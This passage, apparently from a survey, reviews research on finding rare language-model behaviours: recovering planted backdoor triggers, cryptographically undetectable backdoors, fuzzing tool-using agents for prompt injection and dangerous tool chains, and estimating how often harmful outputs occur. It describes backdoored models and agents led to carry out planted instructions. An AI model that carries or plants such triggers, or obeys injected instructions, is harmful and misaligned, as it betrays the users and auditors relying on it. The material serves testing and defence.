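Transformers are harder because attention, the operation by which one token's computation draws on other tokens, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the result is no longer piecewise linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, note that existing methods enclose such operations in simpler shapes, and that these loose approximations cause frequent false alarms. They improve the precision and test their method on sentiment classifiers, checking whether small changes to the input can change the classification.

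*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) targets models the size of BERT-tiny (about 4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million in its smallest version). Its certificates cover small neighborhoods of inputs. In one experiment on BERT-tiny's first layer, the inputs were sets of five sentences that paraphrase one another. If verification researchers are still working toward this scale, models with billions of parameters are probably far out of range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification over many processors, which should help with larger models.

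More processors won't make the search space manageable, though. A robustness proof covers only inputs close to one given text, while an eliciting prompt could be anywhere in the space of prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may need as many queries as there are inputs, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 20 tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification has to be limited to sets of inputs with a compact description, such as a formal grammar. A solver would also need a formula for the behavior, which is easy to write for "the sentiment label changes" but not for "the answer is manipulative." A tester could include a judge model in the formula, but the ARCA experiments suggest that the solver may then find a prompt that fools the judge.

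### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

There is one setting in which exact recovery of a prompt works very well. A hidden state is the list of activations at one token position after one of the model's layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. The argument has three steps:

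1. Take two different prompts and consider the distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The function is smooth in a strong sense (it is real-analytic), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve drawn on a plane.
2. One can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different states, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
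3. Training starts from random weights, which have probability zero of landing on the thin set, and gradient descent doesn't move them onto it.

The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs together. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but when Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two prompts with the same final state.

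Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this to reconstruct a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 2 million checks instead of 10¹⁰⁰. The greybox fuzzer had the same advantage on the "bad!" program. On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average. A version that tried candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour. HardPrompts, a gradient-based method that optimizes the prompt as a whole, ran for 1.7 hours per prompt and recovered none of the prompts.

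None of this yields a prompt for a chosen behavior, because SipIt needs the hidden states that the unknown prompt would produce. The tester knows only the desired response, which countless sets of hidden states could lead to. Inventing hidden states wouldn't help, because there are finitely many prompts but a continuous space of states, so nearly every invented state belongs to no prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also stresses that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense, and that an arbitrary input built to match a model's outputs may look nothing like the original. Even with the correct final state, the tester would need an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work.

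### Finding triggers that researchers planted

A search for rare behavior is hard to evaluate when nobody knows what there is to find, so researchers train a backdoor into the model. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers the trigger.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, August 2025) describes ways to search for an unknown trigger when the behavior is already known. The triggers were defined by their meaning. For instance, one version of Llama 3.1 8B replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request involved fruit. The simplest method computes the gradient of that reply's loss with respect to the model's activations on ordinary prompts, then compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks activations down into components, called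 features, many of which have a readable description. The features that would most increase the probability of the reply are clues to the trigger. In this example, the top two concerned fruit and harvests.

A second model responded only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports. The gradient first pointed to snow, and it pointed to fruit only when the prompts already mentioned snow. A more elaborate method found both at once by learning a steering vector, a change to the activations that causes the behavior, built from as few features as possible. Hua designed the third trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin recovered it without being told what it was, by testing prompts that combined several of the suggested features.

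The methods recovered all three toy triggers when given the reply. Versions that searched for any large change in the activations, without being given the reply, failed even on the fruit example. Every method also failed in the more realistic settings. In one, a model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, and the search couldn't get from the warning about bananas to peanuts. In another, the researchers tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified Llama. The steering vectors did make the models give the desired answers, but the vectors' features had no visible connection to the trigger.

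Qin and colleagues suggest that a fixed reply may be a poor target when the model would phrase the answer differently. They also call the successes weak evidence because the toy replies mention the subject of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) points to another possible reason. In models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a vector that produces a behavior may act on a later stage of the computation and reveal little about what normally triggers the behavior.

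Microsoft researchers took a different route. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for fixed strings without knowing the trigger or the behavior. They judge a search over the whole vocabulary to be infeasible and start from the model's memory instead:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different decoding settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
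2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the effect. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately, with very little attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens. A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable and change it from what it would have been.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts.

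The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner's first step resembles RedQueen more than gradient descent because it finds the expected value already written somewhere and copies it.

A search can also succeed without finding the exact trigger, whereas a fuzzer has to match a magic number exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

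Triggers defined by meaning are harder to catch this way, because the model has no fixed string to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that someone planting a backdoor could train the model to ignore inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it.

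### Triggers that nobody can find

The hardest possible trigger is the counterpart of a checksum or a password hash. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a checksum. The backdoor divides the numbers in a classifier's input into n groups and activates only if each group's count of nonnegative numbers is odd or even as a secret pattern requires. A random input activates it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing is hopeless at the suggested n of around 2,000. But anyone who can read the network can find the pattern and adjust any input to fit it.

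They close this gap by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored network contains only the public key, and it produces the attacker's chosen output when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester who can read every weight might notice the checking mechanism, but would have to forge a signature to activate it. As with a cryptographic hash, gradients don't help, and a constraint solver would have to break the signature scheme.

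This argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. For two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the existence of a backdoor from someone with all the weights and training data. That result needs more specific assumptions about the difficulty of certain lattice problems or of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. Draguns and colleagues did something similar for transformers in 2024. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that they compiled cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights.

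All these backdoors require someone to build them deliberately, by writing the weights or tampering with the randomness used in training. Kaneko argues that training on poisoned examples alone can't plant a trigger this strong, because training can't teach a model a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. If a training procedure can teach a model to distinguish triggers from other inputs, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could run it and learn the distinction too.

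Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. One copy of each model learned to react to the triggers, and another learned to identify them, with up to 10,000 triggers as examples. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the backdoor on new inputs | Accuracy of the defender |
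|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with secret weights leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the models partly memorized their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a working signature check by accident, since such a check is far more complicated than a weighted sum.

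This argument doesn't show that every trigger from ordinary training is easy to find, because the defender starts with labeled examples of triggers, which an auditor doesn't have. A random 20-token password is easy to learn from examples, but if the model responds to nothing else and never leaks it, finding it from scratch means guessing among 10¹⁰⁰ strings. In a separate experiment, Kaneko measured how much harder the task is without starting examples. The triggers required particular strings to appear together, and Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed candidates given only the backdoor's output. For one or two strings, a defender could learn the rule from these candidates as easily as from correctly labeled data. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

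The argument also covers only models that check signatures themselves. A model that can call an outside program to verify them doesn't have to learn how, and Kaneko explicitly leaves that case out.

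## What changes when the target is an agent that calls tools?

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that lets the model act by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary functions that search the web, read files, query databases or run commands. A typical agent works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools.
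2. The model replies in a fixed format with the name of a tool and the arguments to give it. If the user asks for 1 + 1, the model might name a calculator and supply "1+1".
3. The program reads the reply and calls the tool. It then passes the result to the user, or back to the model, which may choose another tool.

Only the second step happens inside the neural network. The rest is code with functions, branches and a call graph, so a tester can again pick a location in the code as the target. Security testers usually pick a sink, a function that can do damage if an outsider controls its arguments, such as one that runs commands. But the input is still a prompt, and it can affect the sink only through the model's output.

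### Steering a prompt toward a function

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer for agents. It follows the call graph backward from each sink to the tool that contains it. A language model reads the function names along this path, infers what the tool is for, and writes a seed request that should make the agent use the tool.

Control-flow distance alone is a poor way to choose seeds when the target is an agent that calls tools. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a web search, a document search, and a document search that checks permissions. Only the last contains the sink. A single general line of code calls whichever tool the model names, so the call graph has no edge from that line to any particular tool. The other two tools may also be equally far from the sink. But a prompt that triggers the plain document search is a better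 seed than one that triggers the web search, because adding a mention of permissions might be enough to make the model pick the tool that contains the sink.

AgentFuzz therefore gives each seed the score

F = 0.5·S + 0.5·D − P.

S is a semantic score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigns by comparing the functions that ran with those on the route to the sink. D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance to the sink from any function that ran, or 0 if the graph shows no route. P is a penalty that grows by 0.3 each time the fuzzer picks the seed, which keeps the fuzzer from getting stuck.

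Suppose seed A has S = 8 but no known route, and seed B, aimed at a different route, has S = 3 and a distance of 1. Their scores are 4 and 2, so the fuzzer picks A. After seven picks, A's score has dropped to 1.9, so the fuzzer picks B. At distances of 1 or more, D adds at most half a point to the score, while S can add five, so the semantic score mostly determines which seed is picked.

AgentFuzz mutates prompts in two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the prompt, taking earlier attempts into account. If the agent used the right tool but the argument failed a check in the code, AgentFuzz uses concolic execution and the Z3 solver to compute an argument that passes. It then finds the part of the prompt that the agent's model had copied into the old argument and replaces it to match the new one. This resembles RedQueen's method of copying expected values into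 an input. It depends on the agent's model passing data along unchanged, so the solver doesn't need to analyze the neural network.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents containing 828 calls to sinks, fuzzing each call for five minutes. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 agents, and the team confirmed that all were exploitable. LLMSmith, which only analyzes the code, made 342 reports, of which 10 were correct.

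The team also inspected 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw, which takes two messages to trigger. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in total. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the reported recall of 97 percent, measured against 35 known flaws, is too high.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) uses directed fuzzing to find requests that make an agent exhaust its computing resources. It reports 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

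### Targets that need several tools

Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each call is reasonable for the task, but together they run untrusted code from the web.

ChainFuzzer looks for such sequences in four stages:

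1. It finds the tools in which an input can influence a dangerous function. In 20 agents with 998 tools, there were 199.
2. It works backward from these tools. It links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one writes to a file or database that the other reads. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need, which left 2,388 chains.
3. It writes a request for each chain, runs the agent, and compares the actual tool calls with the intended ones. If they differ, a language model looks for the reason, such as a file that the agent never created, and edits the relevant part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
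4. It sends test data along the chain and checks for an unsafe effect at the sink.

The third stage uses partial progress much as the greybox fuzzer did on the "bad!" program. If the agent makes three of five calls correctly, ChainFuzzer can keep the part of the request that worked and repair the rest.

In a test on 200 chains, the agents followed the intended chain in 27 percent of runs with the original requests and 95 percent with the repaired ones. The chains averaged 3.7 links, or nearly five tools. An agent that chose correctly three times out of four would get five calls in a row right only 24 percent of the time, so even a fairly reliable agent can often fail on a long chain.

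Some requests worked almost every time, however, while many others rarely did. If every original request had worked 27 percent of the time, only about one in 700 would have succeeded five times in a row, but 9.5 percent did. This unevenness makes repair easier, because a failed run is more likely to reflect a fault in the request than bad luck.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of them required more than one tool. Without the repair stage, it confirmed only 96. The whole test took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens.

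ChainFuzzer's requests tell the agent which steps to take and in what order. They are a little like the trivial solutions in string elicitation, where a prompt asks the model to repeat the target text. A confirmed flaw shows that the agent's code lets untrusted data reach a sink, but not that an ordinary request would cause this. That may be enough evidence if an attacker can write the request, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the agent does for ordinary users.

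### Tool calls as feedback

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of AFLGo's creators, Böhme and Roychoudhury, identifies three ways greybox fuzzing doesn't fit agents.

Branch coverage doesn't track what an agent does, because the agent can run the same code whether the model chooses a tool that reads a file or one that overwrites it. Byte-level mutation also breaks prompts, whether or not the model has tools. And an ordinary fuzzer only submits an input and records what happens. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing an agent may take another agent, which talks with it and decides during the conversation when to use fuzzing. They built one to test OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant.

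VeriGrey replaces branch coverage with the sequence of tools that the agent calls. A few added lines of code log each call's name and arguments. VeriGrey keeps any prompt that produces a new sequence as a seed. A seed gets one unit of energy for using a new tool, one for a new pair of consecutive calls, and one for a new sequence overall. If earlier runs had produced only "search, read", then "read, search" would get two units and "search, read, send" would get three.

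Unlike neuron coverage, VeriGrey's log records the agent's actions. But it still measures novelty rather than distance to the target, so a harmless new sequence gets as much energy as one that brings the agent closer to the target. The log also includes arguments, and if VeriGrey compares those too, rewording a search query would be enough to make a sequence count as new.

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. It tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material a tool returns, such as an email. The experiment covered 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 planted goals each. The fuzzer had up to 100 runs per task to make the agent carry out these goals. The table shows the percentage of goals that the agent carried out at least once.

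| Model behind the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 |

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the black-box fuzzer's, a relative gain of 88 percent, though the abstract calls it a 33 percent gain. Only part of this gain comes from feedback about which tools the agent called, because VeriGrey also takes the user's task into account when it mutates prompts. Success with GPT-4.1 fell from 70.7 to 59.6 percent without the feedback and to 44.0 percent without the task-aware mutation, so the mutation mattered more. The black-box fuzzer was also the team's own version of an existing method whose code wasn't available.

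Feedback helped most on hard goals, many of which take several steps. Without it, success on these goals fell by half, from 43.3 to 21.6 percent, while success on easy goals fell only from 88.1 to 79.1 percent. This makes sense, since a goal that takes a single call leaves little partial progress to record. In a separate test, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, twice tried and failed to follow a planted instruction, using a new command each time, and a later attempt succeeded. A judge that recorded only success or failure would have scored the two failed attempts the same as a refusal.

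### The model's choice of tool

In a directed fuzzer for agents, graph distance describes the route through the code but not how close the model was to choosing a different tool. Two ablation experiments suggest that this omission matters a great deal.

One is from AgentFuzz. The other is from TrustProbe, a fuzzer for skills, which are packages of instructions that users install in an agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustProbe, which reuses AgentFuzz's scoring but sets the distance score to 10/(1 + d), where d is the number of calls left to the sink, so distance can count as much as meaning. TrustProbe's initial seeds exposed 75 flaws, and mutation exposed 29 more. The table shows how the choice of seeds affected the number of flaws found.

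| How the fuzzer chose seeds | AgentFuzz, all flaws | TrustProbe, flaws found by mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and distance | 34 | 29 |
| Distance only | 27 | 11 |
| At random | 26 | 9 |

In both cases, distance alone was barely better than choosing at random. The numbers are small, and the distance-only version of TrustProbe also chose how to mutate seeds without the semantic score, which may have hurt it further. But we would expect this pattern if the hard part is getting the model to pick the right tool, because many seeds look equally far from the target until it does.

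To confirm a flaw, a test must reach the sink, and the skill must also control what the model passes to it. TrustProbe therefore confirmed only 104 flaws, although it reached 1,150 of 1,566 routes.

AgentFuzz's success may not carry over to newer agents. Wang and colleagues ran it on four of them for 57 hours, with about 2,425 attempts, and confirmed no flaws, while TrustProbe found 20 in the same agents. AgentFuzz sends direct prompts and TrustProbe installs skills, which partly explains the difference. Only 7 of the 20 flaws could be reproduced by sending the skill's text as a direct prompt, but AgentFuzz missed those 7 too.

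*VIPER-MCP* (2026) first looks for a request that makes the model select the right tool, then uses feedback from the tool's code to move closer to the sink. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) avoid the model's choice of tool by fuzzing each tool's code directly, guided by ordinary code coverage. They argue that a tool should be safe whatever arguments the model sends. A language model reads the tool's description beforehand to help select security checks and write seeds, but it takes no part in the fuzzing.

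ToFu spent one minute on each tool and found 253 reproducible bugs across 273 servers (programs that offer tools to agents). VIPER-MCP's code analysis flagged 48 of the same servers, and its prompts confirmed flaws in 11. The comparison is rough because VIPER-MCP looks for only three kinds of flaw, which account for 74 of ToFu's bugs. ToFu seems better for checking whether a tool is safe, but it can't show whether a model would ever send the harmful argument.

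Limiting the model's choice of tools can also protect an agent. On a subset of AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that allows only the tools a user's task seems to need. It cut VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7 to 17.4 percent, while the agent's success rate on tasks without planted instructions fell only from 85.0 to 81.7 percent.

Many unwanted behaviors have no code location of their own. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person calls the same function as one that emails it to the right person, so both runs have a distance of zero to that function. The runs differ in the address the model wrote, and a search for this behavior again needs a judge's score or the model's token probabilities to guide it.

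## What does a search reveal about how rare a behavior is?

An auditor may want to know whether any prompt makes a model show a behavior, or how often the model will show it in ordinary use. A directed search answers the first question if it finds one prompt that clearly produces the behavior. That result gives little information about frequency, because users don't choose their prompts the way a search does.

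Each prompt x has an elicitation probability p(x), and the rate of the behavior in use is the average of p(x) over the prompts that users send. A search might find a prompt with p(x) = 0.5 that no user will ever type, and it might miss the prompts that account for nearly all real instances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) raise both problems in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and explain that optimization can miss common cases by searching the wrong kind of prompt or getting stuck.

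Whether a prompt "works" also depends on how many responses the tester samples, as Broadwater and Broadwater found. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when the team sampled 10,000 responses to each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

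### Zero hits in a random sample

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 user prompts at random, samples one response to each, and never sees the behavior. If the true rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^10,000. At r = 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5 percent, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher. In general, for n prompts, solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

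This is a weak guarantee for a large deployment, because a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 3,000 events in 10 million requests. To be 95 percent confident of fewer than one event on average in that deployment, the tester would need 30 million responses without seeing the behavior, three times the number of requests in the deployment. At ten responses a second, that would take about 35 days.

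The 3/n bound assumes that the tester draws prompts independently and with the same probabilities as users do. A directed search does neither, so if it finds nothing in 10,000 attempts, 3/n is not a bound on the behavior's rate in use. All the attempts may have been in a region of prompts unrelated to the behavior.

A successful search can, however, give a lower bound on the behavior's overall rate if the tester knows how common the prompts it found are. This is an advantage of searching for categories of query, as Rahn and colleagues do. If a category covers one query in 100,000 and leads to the behavior 30 percent of the time, the overall rate is at least 3 in a million. A tester who also had the random sample above could place the rate between 3 in a million and 3 in 10,000.

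### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have a similar problem when a fuzzer finds no bugs. They use the term "residual risk" for the probability that the next input would reveal one. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a statistical sampling process and borrows its methods from ecology. Each piece of code is like a species, and each run of the program is like a field trip that records some of the species. Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have yet to see.

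A run that covered code no other run covered would have discovered something new even if it had come last. The share of such runs therefore estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next run will cover something new. If 12 of 10,000 runs each covered something unique, the discovery probability is about 0.0012. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as something new, so the discovery probability is an upper bound on the residual risk.

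The Good–Turing estimator, the usual formula for the chance that the next run reaches new code, counts pieces of code seen once instead of the runs that contain them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how this can fail with an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and covers about a thousand new blocks at once. The formula then gives 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability, while counting the runs gives 3/100. In black-box fuzzing of eight real programs, counting runs reduced the median error to a fifth. The estimate was still a loose bound on the risk of a bug, since most new code contains none. On four programs with known bugs, the average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk.

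Greybox fuzzing makes the problem harder because the fuzzer changes how it generates inputs as it runs. Each new seed makes some errors easier to reach, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators made for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk, so an engineer who relies on them may stop the campaign orders of magnitude too early.

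Correcting for adaptive bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested several estimators on greybox campaigns. One, called Reset, was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another, Mean Local, makes a separate estimate for each seed and was typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times too high when changed to count runs.

A prompt search that learns from its scores has the same bias. A more basic limit for language models is that residual risk describes the next input the search will generate, not the next one a user will send. It can help a tester decide when to stop searching, but it doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs when people use the model.

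### Reweighting what a search finds

A tester can correct for an unrepresentative search with importance sampling, which weights each prompt by how likely it is in ordinary use relative to the search. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability under the search. If the tester draws n prompts from Q, the estimated rate of the behavior in ordinary use is the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the hits, divided by n.

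Suppose a certain word appears in one ordinary prompt per million and always triggers the behavior. The tester draws 1,000 prompts from a modified distribution in which one prompt in ten contains the word. About 100 of them trigger the behavior, and each gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of triggering the behavior even once.

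Suppose a second word also triggers the behavior. It appears in nine of every million ordinary prompts but in only one of every million drawn from the modified distribution, and it raises the true rate from one in a million to ten in a million. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the tester sees only the first word and reports one in a million. In the remaining test, the second word appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to almost one in a hundred. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is ten times too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the sample.

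### Estimating rates over prompts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general task low probability estimation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports experiments by Wu and Hilton on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. An input produced the behavior if the model's most probable next token was a chosen target. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method the equivalent of about 65,000 runs of the model. If the true rate is one in 10 million, 65,000 random inputs have less than a 1 percent chance of producing the behavior even once.

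One form of importance sampling uses gradients to identify tokens that favor the target, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through complete prompts, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models tested, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

Activation extrapolation is an alternative that doesn't need any hits. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the final activations, from which the model computes its token scores. In Wu and Hilton's main version, the tester splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. With 65,000 samples there are over 4 billion combinations, but an efficient algorithm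 computes the share without listing them. The estimate is wrong if a and b, though uncorrelated, still depend on each other.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. But ARC is more interested in extrapolation, and illustrates why with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. An estimate can therefore be accurate without finding an example, which would be valuable for triggers that no search can find.

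Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another method on the same models and targets. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Their version works on activations:

1. Start with a population of activations from ordinary inputs. Score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
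2. Set a threshold that only some of the population passes, and record what share that is.
3. Discard the rest, copy the survivors, and move the copies around at random. Reject any move that falls below the threshold, and favor activations that look typical of ordinary inputs.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token is ahead. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the population passes at each of seven thresholds, the estimated rate is one in 10 million. A greybox fuzzer also keeps inputs that made partial progress, but it doesn't track how unlikely that progress was.

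On the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no hits and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, especially for these targets. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from target to target. Splitting generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more.

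Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Splitting relies on a fitted description of ordinary activations, and errors in the far tail of that description carry over to the estimate. It may also count activations that no prompt can produce. Wu and Hilton's measurements of the true rates are uncertain too, because they used about 4.3 billion random inputs, which give only around four hits for an event with a probability of one in a billion. All these results come from very small models, random strings and single tokens, so they don't show how well any of the methods would work on a chatbot with real users.

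### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues use larger models and more realistic prompts. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a random sample, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger sample. The forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

A prompt with elicitation probability p gets the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The ten highest scores are each plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the tail has the expected form, these points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to rarer prompts. Along this line, −ln p for the highest-scoring prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

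In the following example, −ln p halves each time. A tester who measured the first two rows would forecast the other two.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

In this case, a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly not elicit the behavior, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that often does.

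Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the team computed the probability that several Claude models would reply to a request with one fixed harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the team used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

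The advantage was greater when they forecast how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a set threshold. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Extrapolating from typical prompts evidently predicts the worst ones poorly.

Like any target text, the fixed sentence covers only one wording. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

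They also used the forecasts to choose between spending a search budget on many prompts from a small model and spending it on fewer prompts from a larger one. Choosing by forecast was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

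A forecast of the worst prompt can miss risk that is spread across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior, none looks dangerous, but the chance that the behavior occurs at least once is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk separately.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but attackers will change their prompts when the old ones fail. The tests covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, which is far short of billions of queries. The forecast would probably also miss a backdoor, because if no tested prompt comes near the trigger, the elicitation probabilities contain no information about what the trigger does. The tester can't fill the sample with prompts from a directed search, because the highest scores would then reflect the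 search and not what users send.

### Estimating the rate for one prompt

Measuring p(x) for a single prompt takes many responses if the behavior is rare. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling here too, but over responses instead of prompts. They draw responses from an unsafe proposal model and weight each hit by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. The propensity bound averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it gives only a lower bound. T-Fuzz similarly looks for crashes in an altered program before checking the original.

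The proposal model is the target with a vector added to its activations. The vector is the difference between the target's average activations on unsafe and safe examples, and adding it makes harmful answers more likely. Scaling the vector up too much makes the responses so unlike the target's own that the importance weights become very uneven, and a few hits dominate the estimate.

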